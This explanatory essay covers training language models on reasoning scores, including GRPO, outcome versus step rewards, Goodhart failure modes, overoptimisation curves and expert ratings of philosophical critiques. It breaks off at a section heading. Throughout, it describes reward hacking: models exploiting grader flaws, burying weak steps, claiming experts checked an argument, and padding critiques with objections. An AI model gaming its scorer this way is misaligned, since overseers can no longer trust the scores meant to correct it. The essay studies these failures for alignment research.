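# Scoring the quality of a model's reasoning and training on the score

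## What a reasoning score is, and why anyone would train on one

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Leading models now write out their reasoning before answering hard questions, which helps them get mathematics, programming and science questions right. This written reasoning is called the *reasoning trace*. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) splits each case into a query (the question plus any accompanying documents), a trace, and a final answer.

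A *reasoning score* is any number that rates the quality of a trace. An expert might mark the trace, a program might count its steps or check its sums, or a second language model might grade it against a list of criteria. The obvious next step is to train the model to raise its score. It is hard to tell whether the model then reasons better or only scores better, because the score is often the best evidence anyone has about the reasoning.

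### Training on the answer alone

The simplest way to train a reasoning model does not use the content of its trace. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. When a computer can check the answer, no person has to assign the rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists such checks, including known solutions for mathematics, unit tests for code and proof checkers for theorems. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. In the simplest case, it is 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

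*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular method for turning those ones and zeros into training, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a whole group of solutions. Each solution $i$ then gets an "advantage", which is its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the policy writes 16 solutions and 4 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the text of the right solutions more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

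GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and measures this drift with the *KL divergence*. To compute it, we sample texts from the trained model, divide each text's probability under that model by its probability under the reference copy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the reference copy gets a question right half the time and the trained model always gets it right, with no other change, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

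DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this recipe to a general-purpose base model. The company sampled 16 outputs per question and rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces got much longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though it wasn't rewarded for either. The KL penalty was light (a weight of 0.001), and the company replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it started.

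### Two routes to one quarter

Now take a much easier question: simplify 16/64. Here are two traces that get it right.

- *Division:* "Both numbers divide by 16. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. The answer is 1/4."
- *Crossing out:* "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom. Cross them both out. The answer is 1/4."

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, only by luck. Crossing out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but the true value is about 0.38. Leaving aside trivial cases like 10/20, the trick works for only four two-digit fractions below 1. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use 16/64 to illustrate one of six unsound routes to a right answer. They also found these routes in the output of the leading models of 2025.

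Both traces get an outcome reward of 1. If both are among the four correct solutions in the group of 16, each gets an advantage of +1.73, so the algorithm pushes the model towards crossing out digits as strongly as towards division.

### What "good reasoning" could mean

Almost everyone would say that the division trace is better reasoning. But researchers mean at least six different things by "better reasoning", and which of the two traces ranks higher depends on which meaning is used.

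The most natural quality to score is validity. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps fit with one another and the conclusion. This definition correctly counts division as valid and crossing out as invalid.

The division trace does less well on efficiency. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make efficiency half of their definition of quality, and they mark a trace down for redundant wording, needless restarts and rechecks that don't advance the work. The crossing-out trace does no arithmetic and has nothing to trim, so a score that only counted steps or words could easily rank it first.

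A score can also measure how clear the reasoning is to a reader. Both traces are clear enough for a ten-year-old to follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for something like clarity by giving the question and the trace to a second model and checking whether it can work out the answer. A reader who follows the crossing-out trace exactly will easily get 1/4. Training for clarity can also reduce accuracy. The first model that DeepSeek-AI trained tended to mix languages within a trace, so for its successor the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The traces became more readable, but performance dropped slightly.

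A trace can be valid and clear and still have nothing to do with the answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. They propose testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. Suppose someone edits the division trace to read "64 ÷ 16 = 2" and the model still answers 1/4. The model probably didn't use the division, and may well have recalled the answer from memory. If someone then edits the other trace so that the digits left over are 1 and 5, and the model answers 1/5, it was relying on the invalid method, so the invalid trace scores higher on faithfulness than the valid one.

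A model can also attach a probability to its answer and revise it as it goes. Good reasoning in this sense means changing the probability by the right amount when evidence comes in. A model that crosses out the sixes and then reports 10% confidence because the trick rarely works has handled its beliefs well, even though its arithmetic is bad. If a model divides correctly, finds no mistake, and stays at 60%, its arithmetic is good but it should have become more confident.

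The last meaning is strength of argument, or how much the trace should persuade an informed person who doubts the conclusion. In arithmetic this is hard to tell apart from validity, but elsewhere the difference is soon clear. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had people with relevant expertise rate critiques of short position texts. One critique of an argument for approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, was that voters would still have to think strategically. Four raters gave it at least 0.96 out of 1 for correctness and at least 0.94 for clarity, but their overall ratings ran from 0.27 to 0.35, partly because they thought the issue was only moderately central to the case for approval voting.

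Another candidate is utility, which Lee and Hockenmaier define as whether a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. Researchers often estimate it as the chance of reaching the right answer from that step onwards, which requires an answer key but no human labels. But from the step "cross out both sixes", the chance of ending at 1/4 is close to 100%. A step score based on this estimate can therefore miss the same bad reasoning that an outcome reward misses, even though it looks like a judgement about the reasoning.

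Lee and Hockenmaier document that some papers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the query and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. Two papers can therefore both report improved faithfulness but have measured different things.

### Why want a score at all?

Given that list, why not stick with outcome rewards, which at least have a definite meaning?

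One reason to train on a reasoning score is that rewards based only on the final answer carry very little information. Bista gives the example of a 200-token solution with a wrong final answer. The reward is one number for the whole solution, so it doesn't show which step caused the failure, and training discourages the good steps as much as the bad one. The problem was much bigger for *DeepSeek-R1*, since the first model's traces could run to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536. On the hardest questions, where all 16 attempts fail, the final-answer reward provides no signal. A decent reasoning score could still show which attempt came closest.

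Training on outcomes also rewards lucky answers. Mang and colleagues argue that when a model has a shortcut to the answer, this training reinforces the shortcut along with everything else that worked. The same shortcut might fail on the next problem, as cancelling the 3s in 13/34 does. Nwadike and colleagues stress that people also use traces for debugging and teaching, and in software agents that act on intermediate results, where a wrong step can do harm even if the final answer is right.

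The reason that matters most here is that many important questions have no answer key. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is correct, or whether a thirty-year strategy was wise before the thirty years are up. Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" when it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. They assume that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. Philosophers on opposite sides of a dispute, for example, often agree about which objections are serious even when the dispute lasts for centuries.

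Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a practical direction. Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and Carlsmith wants AI to do a lot of it. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they check experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some parts of alignment, they evaluate the work mainly by thinking about it, and he regards humanity's record there as much weaker. On his account, much of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, so not all of it needs a reasoning score, but the conceptual part has no outcome reward to use instead.

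### The 2022 case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun stated the proposal early and clearly in 2022, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those that developers optimise end to end on final results to those built from steps that a human can understand, with direct supervision of each step. They compare the second kind to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers couldn't launch a hundred telescopes and keep the design that worked, but they trusted the one they built because they understood its modules and its plan well.

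Their first argument is about which abilities AI acquires. Outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect for multi-decade forecasting, policy and alignment research, but easy to collect for keeping people glued to videos or persuading them in short conversations. If developers can only train on outcomes, AI will get good at the tasks with easy outcome data well before the others. Their second argument, about safety, is that an outcome measure is always a stand-in for what people really want. A capable enough system under pressure to raise that measure will find ways to make things look good without making them good, by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easiest. If people understand what every part of a system does and why, the system doesn't need an outcome measure that it could game.

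Both arguments assume, as Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge, that people can break long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. They also concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, which is why it attracts developers. They called the race between the two approaches "up in the air".

Outcome training then worked very well in mathematics and code. DeepSeek-AI gave two reasons for not scoring the reasoning. The first was a hypothesis that human ideas about how to reason would limit what the model could discover. The second was that learned reward models, including ones that score the process, had proved vulnerable to *reward hacking* in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

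That second reason is almost the reverse of the 2022 safety argument. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision to remove what a system could game. But training on a score for the process differs from supervising the process, because the score is itself a flawed measure that the model is under pressure to raise. The safety argument therefore applies to reasoning scores only to the extent that they are hard to fool. The argument about forecasting and policy holds up better, since a flawed score may still be useful where there would otherwise be no training signal.

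### Measuring, selecting and training

The general worry, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. How serious this problem is depends on how people use the score, which they commonly do in three ways.

Developers can use a reasoning score to *measure*, *select* or *train*. Measuring means grading traces the model has already written. Selecting is usually done with *best-of-N*, which samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Training uses the score as a reward.

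Suppose one trace in a hundred contains something that wrongly earns it a top score, such as a very confident tone over a bad argument. Someone who is only measuring gets 1% of the grades badly wrong, which hardly changes the average. Someone who selects the best of 16 traces will have at least one of these among them about 15% of the time, and will pick one. With the best of 100, that rises to 63%. Training gives these traces a positive advantage whenever they appear beside ordinary ones, so the next batch contains more of them, and the rate can climb from 1% towards 100%. Training can also gradually build up tricks that the original model would almost never have produced.

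*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same difference in terms of KL divergence. Best-of-N searches close to the starting model. Its divergence is at most log N − (N−1)/N (restated in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, 2025), which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and only about 10 for N = 60,000. The true divergence can be far lower, and in one example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) it never exceeds log 2, however large N gets. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from where the last one finished. However, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a model can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward. More pressure on the score therefore doesn't always cause proportionally more damage.

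Zhang and colleagues used a single reasoning score in all three ways. They trained a reward model on pairs of traces that had both reached the right answer, so that it couldn't just learn to spot correct answers. They tested it on 1,500 held-out comparisons, then reported gains of up to 19.3% from using it for selection and up to 3.9% from training on it. Another language model had labelled the comparisons, so this test measured agreement with that model's judgements. Even perfect agreement would not show how reliable the score remains after a policy has been trained for thousands of updates to raise it.

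## Theory: what happens to a proxy when it is optimised

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Every reasoning score is a proxy for good reasoning, and all of them are sometimes wrong. We can use theory to work out which kinds of error are harmless when a model is trained on the score and which are ruinous, but not to find out which errors a particular score makes.

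### Four ways a proxy fails

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) briefly describes. A reasoning score can fail in all four ways.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a judge model (a language model that grades another model's text) is randomly generous to some traces and harsh to others. The highest-scoring trace out of a hundred is probably good, but it probably also got a generous mark. This kind of failure is the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how much noise there is can lower the high scores to match.

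In *extremal* failure, a pattern that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds outside it. For example, among traces of a few hundred words, those that recheck their sums may well be better, but a trace that rechecks the same sum four hundred times is not.

*Causal* failure happens when the score rewards something that accompanies good reasoning but doesn't produce it. For example, careful writers often use "on the other hand" because they have thought of an objection. If the score rewards this phrase, a model can learn to write it without thinking of any objection.

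*Adversarial* failure requires a model that works against the grader. The model might hide its weakest step in a long paragraph, or add a sentence claiming that experts have already checked the argument.

### Best-of-N with well-behaved error

In the noise case, suppose each trace has an unobserved quality $Q$ and a score $S = Q + E$, where $E$ is error. Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent standard normal variables. We pick a trace by best-of-$N$.

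The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. To find how much of this is quality, we can use a formula that Gao and colleagues give for normal errors. With both means at zero, it reads:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or 1.25. For best-of-1000, the winning score averages 4.58 and the quality 2.29. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of quality will overestimate the improvement by a factor of two. But expected quality keeps rising as $N$ grows, so stronger selection does no harm.

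### Best-of-N with heavy-tailed error

The error could instead be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, the probability of an error above $x$ is roughly $1.1/x^3$ for large $x$. An error above 10 occurs about once in a thousand draws from this distribution, but essentially never from a standard normal.

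This distribution also has a variance of 3, so a fair comparison needs a normal error with the same variance. The table gives the expected quality of the winning trace in each case.

| Traces sampled | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

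With normal error, the most likely way to get a very high score is to combine good quality with a large positive error. With heavy-tailed error, a single enormous error is much more likely than any such combination, so the top-scoring trace is the one with the largest error, and its quality is close to average. For large scores in this example, the expected quality of a trace with score $s$ is about $4/s$, so a higher score is evidence of lower quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that if the error has a power-law tail heavier than that of the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

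At $N$ = 16, the two errors with variance 3 give almost identical results, so an experimenter who tried only best-of-16 could not tell which of the two they had.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the limiting result for a slightly different kind of selection, which accepts any output whose score exceeds a threshold. If error and quality are independent, and error has a heavy enough tail compared with quality, then expected quality falls back to its average before selection as the threshold rises. In the limit, the gain in score comes entirely from error.

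They also showed that a KL penalty may not help. With the heavy-tailed error above, a policy could behave exactly as before 99% of the time and produce a trace with an error above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. The original model would produce such a trace about once in a billion samples. This change raises the average score by more than 10, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the policy instead produces an error above a million once in 100,000 samples, the average score still rises by more than 10, and the divergence drops to 0.0003. With standard normal error, no policy with a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average error by more than about 0.55.

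The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case quality might improve too.

### Light tails are not enough

When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the news is good. Kwa and colleagues proved that if quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's quality grow without limit. The trouble is the word "independent". They give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal and the error is zero for every output except those with quality between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Nothing here is heavy-tailed, and at every level of quality the score is right on average. But as the threshold rises, nearly all the outputs that pass come from that middle range and owe their scores to lucky errors.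 Expected quality therefore never gets above 1, however hard we select, whereas with independent light-tailed error it would grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

A judge might score excellent and terrible arguments accurately but be erratic about the large middle group of plausible-sounding ones. Under enough optimisation pressure, arguments from that middle group fill the top of its ranking.

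Capping the score does rule out heavy tails, and many reasoning scores are already capped, for example at 10 out of 10. It does not rule out harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a tiny example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the model produces it | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
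| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary outputs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, which most people would consider excellent for a reasoning score. The average quality is 0.74. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84 because the good output is usually selected. But best-of-16 lowers it to 0.76 as the hack starts to appear, and best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, far worse than not selecting at all.

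### Is any proxy completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never mislead. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns by the true standard and by the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

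$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

They proved that this is almost impossible. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that we can change a policy's probabilities slightly in any direction and stay inside the set. Then, unless the true reward is trivial (gives every policy the same value), an unhackable proxy must either be trivial itself or rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

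Even a score that ranks all individual traces correctly can fail this test. Suppose good, mediocre and bad traces have qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a judge scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always writes mediocre traces has an average quality of 0.6 and an average score of 0.5. A policy that writes good traces 55% of the time and bad ones 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers the quality, because the judge slightly undervalues mediocre traces. To be safe across all mixtures, the score would need gaps between traces that are exactly proportional to the gaps in quality.

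Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues found that such sets always have a non-trivial unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition under which this holds. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial proxy can only agree or disagree with the true ranking. The exception is of little practical help because training adjusts probabilities continuously.

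Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. In their example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward undervalues solving climate change, because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that along the way. The theorem gives us reason not to expect a guarantee from the score alone, but it doesn't show how often things go wrong.

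*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on a starting policy's behaviour, and hacking means ending up with less true reward than that policy had. By this definition, best-of-100 in the three-output example is hacking, but best-of-16 is not, because its true reward of 0.76 is still above the starting policy's 0.74.

### The geometry, and a rule for stopping

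If a proxy can't be perfect, we may still be able to stop optimising it before it does damage. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) study this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by its *occupancy measure* $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward is how far its $\eta$ lies in that direction.

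Suppose the true reward and the proxy point in directions less than 90° apart, and training starts somewhere inside the solid. At first, training moves straight along the proxy's direction, which also increases the true reward. Eventually it hits a face and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, which may also lower the true reward.

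This suggests a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that we believe could separate the proxy from the true reward. Stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert,$$

where $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the part of the proxy's direction that lies within the space of possible policies. The left side is how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of distance moved. If $\theta$ is 30°, training should stop once this rate falls below half of its maximum. If the proxy could be at a right angle to the truth, training should hardly start.

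Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall.

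Applying the rule to a reasoning score would require the occupancy measure and the angle between the score and the true reward, and nobody has either. For a language model, the occupancy measure covers every piece of text it might write. Sampling can approximate it, but the estimate is noisy and takes a lot of compute. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, but the angle depends on all possible behaviour, including text that the current model never produces. A score could therefore match the experts on a thousand of the current model's traces and still be at a wide angle to the true reward.

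### The overoptimisation curves

Researchers can also measure how true quality rises and then falls as they optimise a proxy, but measuring it repeatedly takes a huge number of human judgements. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this with a synthetic set-up, using models from the GPT-3 family. They took a reward model (a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer) with 6 billion parameters and treated its output as the true quality. Researchers call such a trusted measurement, kept out of training, a *gold score*. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

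The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is *overoptimisation*: pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the early gains and $\beta$ controls the eventual decline. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 4 and returns to its starting value at a divergence of 16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The team chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the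 results up to $N$ = 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

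These curves rule out the theory that error is only independent normal noise, because the gold score would then never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, in which training pushed the policy towards text unlike anything the proxy had learned from. Kwa and colleagues, who found no heavy tails in the reward models they examined, suspect that error and quality depend on each other. These explanations fit together, because a proxy that fails on strange text makes its largest errors on text that is also bad.

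*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Its gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the output. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, did not remove the decline in this score.

The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

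$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The reasoning is close to that of the best-of-$N$ example. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal draws, and no optimiser can do better than pick the best response it has information about. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. So once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation.

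They checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold score closely, although a simple $\log M$ curve did almost as well for the smallest proxy. The formula implies steeply diminishing returns, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by only about 40%. They optimised by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, so the formula still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

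*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

None of these curves accounts for a policy that deliberately manipulates its grader. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

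### Do outcome rewards breed shortcuts?

So far the theory makes outcome rewards look attractive, since a check against a known answer has very little error to exploit. But *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to argue that training on final answers drives a model towards shortcuts, and that scoring each step removes the shortcuts.

Their main theorem divides the useful content of a question into a shortcut feature $S$ and a reasoning feature $C$. It assumes that $S$ is much easier to learn and that, on the training questions, once you know $S$, knowing $C$ doesn't help you predict whether the answer will earn the reward. Under these assumptions, the model can earn full reward with an internal representation built from $S$ alone, which carries no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ provides.

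The theorem is true, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. If a shortcut already earns all the reward, a model can rely on it. The theorem does not address the more interesting question of whether real training sets contain shortcuts that good. For example, crossing out the matching digits correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4, but this method would fail on almost any varied set of fractions. The claim that training will settle on the shortcut because it is easier to learn is also an unproven assertion about how training behaves.

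The case for scoring steps has the same weakness, because it assumes that a model using a shortcut can't write intermediate steps that pass inspection. Chen and colleagues allow for imperfect graders, as long as the shortcuts the grader misses aren't the ones the model uses. But training on a flawed score tends to push the model towards the shortcuts the grader misses.

The paper's experiment is more interesting than its theorem. It used 472 competition mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes scored 79.2% on the normal problems and 43.6% on the altered ones, while the version trained with step scores scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The differences are large, but the paper hardly describes the training and gives no results for the models before it. The habit of multiplying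 first comes from pretraining, so outcome training may simply have left it unchanged.

Other theory points the opposite way. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a model thinks before predicting whether a solution succeeds, its thinking must contain information about which steps are right if the prediction is accurate, the result can't be guessed from the input alone, and success depends closely on the individual steps. Under these conditions, outcome training can teach a model to track its steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. That factor could be very large for traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

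Together, these results support the claim that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts when the training questions let shortcuts succeed. The stronger claim that outcome training inevitably destroys reasoning does not hold.

### The missing measurement

Nearly everything above depends on the size and shape of the score's error, and theory can't determine either. Kwa and colleagues made one of the few direct attempts to examine them. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence, and doing so would raise average reward by less than 0.03.

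That is mildly reassuring about one general-purpose reward model from 2023, but much less informative about a reasoning score. Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of the whole score, while the theorems are about the error, and their test could not show whether error and quality were independent. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about events that happen once in a billion samples, which reinforcement learning can make common over thousands of updates.

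For a score of philosophical or strategic argument, the error is the gap between the score and a quality that only careful human judgement can estimate. The average gap across ordinary traces is easier to measure, but the three-output example shows that it can reveal little. The important gap is among the highest-scoring traces, including those from models already trained to raise the score.

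## Comparison with experts: rating arguments that have no answer key

The best available check on a reasoning score for a philosophical argument is the judgement of experts, but they disagree about most of the conclusions. The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), by Cooper and colleagues, avoids this problem by using critiques that experts have rated. A model does well if its own ratings of the critiques match the experts' ratings, so nobody has to decide whether the position being criticised is true.

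Utilitarianism is the view that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. One critic objects that in trolley problems, most people's intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences. Another points out that the theory has problems when welfare can be infinite. Someone with no settled view on utilitarianism can still see that the first objection is more central and relies on intuition, and that the second is harder to argue with but nearly irrelevant if the defender only had finite cases in mind.

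The LMCA paper, written in September 2025 and published in July 2026, covers 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The positions come from books, blogs, student coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

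### The rating scale

Raters give each critique seven numbers between 0 and 1. *Centrality* is how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false. *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, so someone who found the position compelling should lower their confidence in it by a quarter. *Correctness* is the share of the critique's own claims that are true, *clarity* is how well a careful reader can determine its meaning, and *dead weight* is the share of the text that contributes nothing. Raters also score whether the critique addresses a single issue. For the *overall* rating, they start with centrality times strength and adjust for insight, errors and padding.

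One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is logically valid, and both premises seem purely descriptive.

Critique A objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Critique B objects to the second premise, which implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The table shows how Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, scored both critiques, and how Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored the first.

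| | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Clarity | Dead weight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A, Cooper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critique A, Opus 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Critique B, Cooper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two other raters agreed with Cooper to within 0.05 on both overall ratings. This was one of Opus 4's largest errors, and Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical in kind, in that the model reached the wrong verdict without thinking very much.

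In the rubric, failed arguments don't lower the product of centrality and strength, so a critique with one good argument and nine bad ones gets the same product as the good argument alone. A model rewarded only on that product in training could list every objection it can think of. The correctness and overall ratings penalize this, so the reward would have to include at least one of them.

### Two ways to count errors

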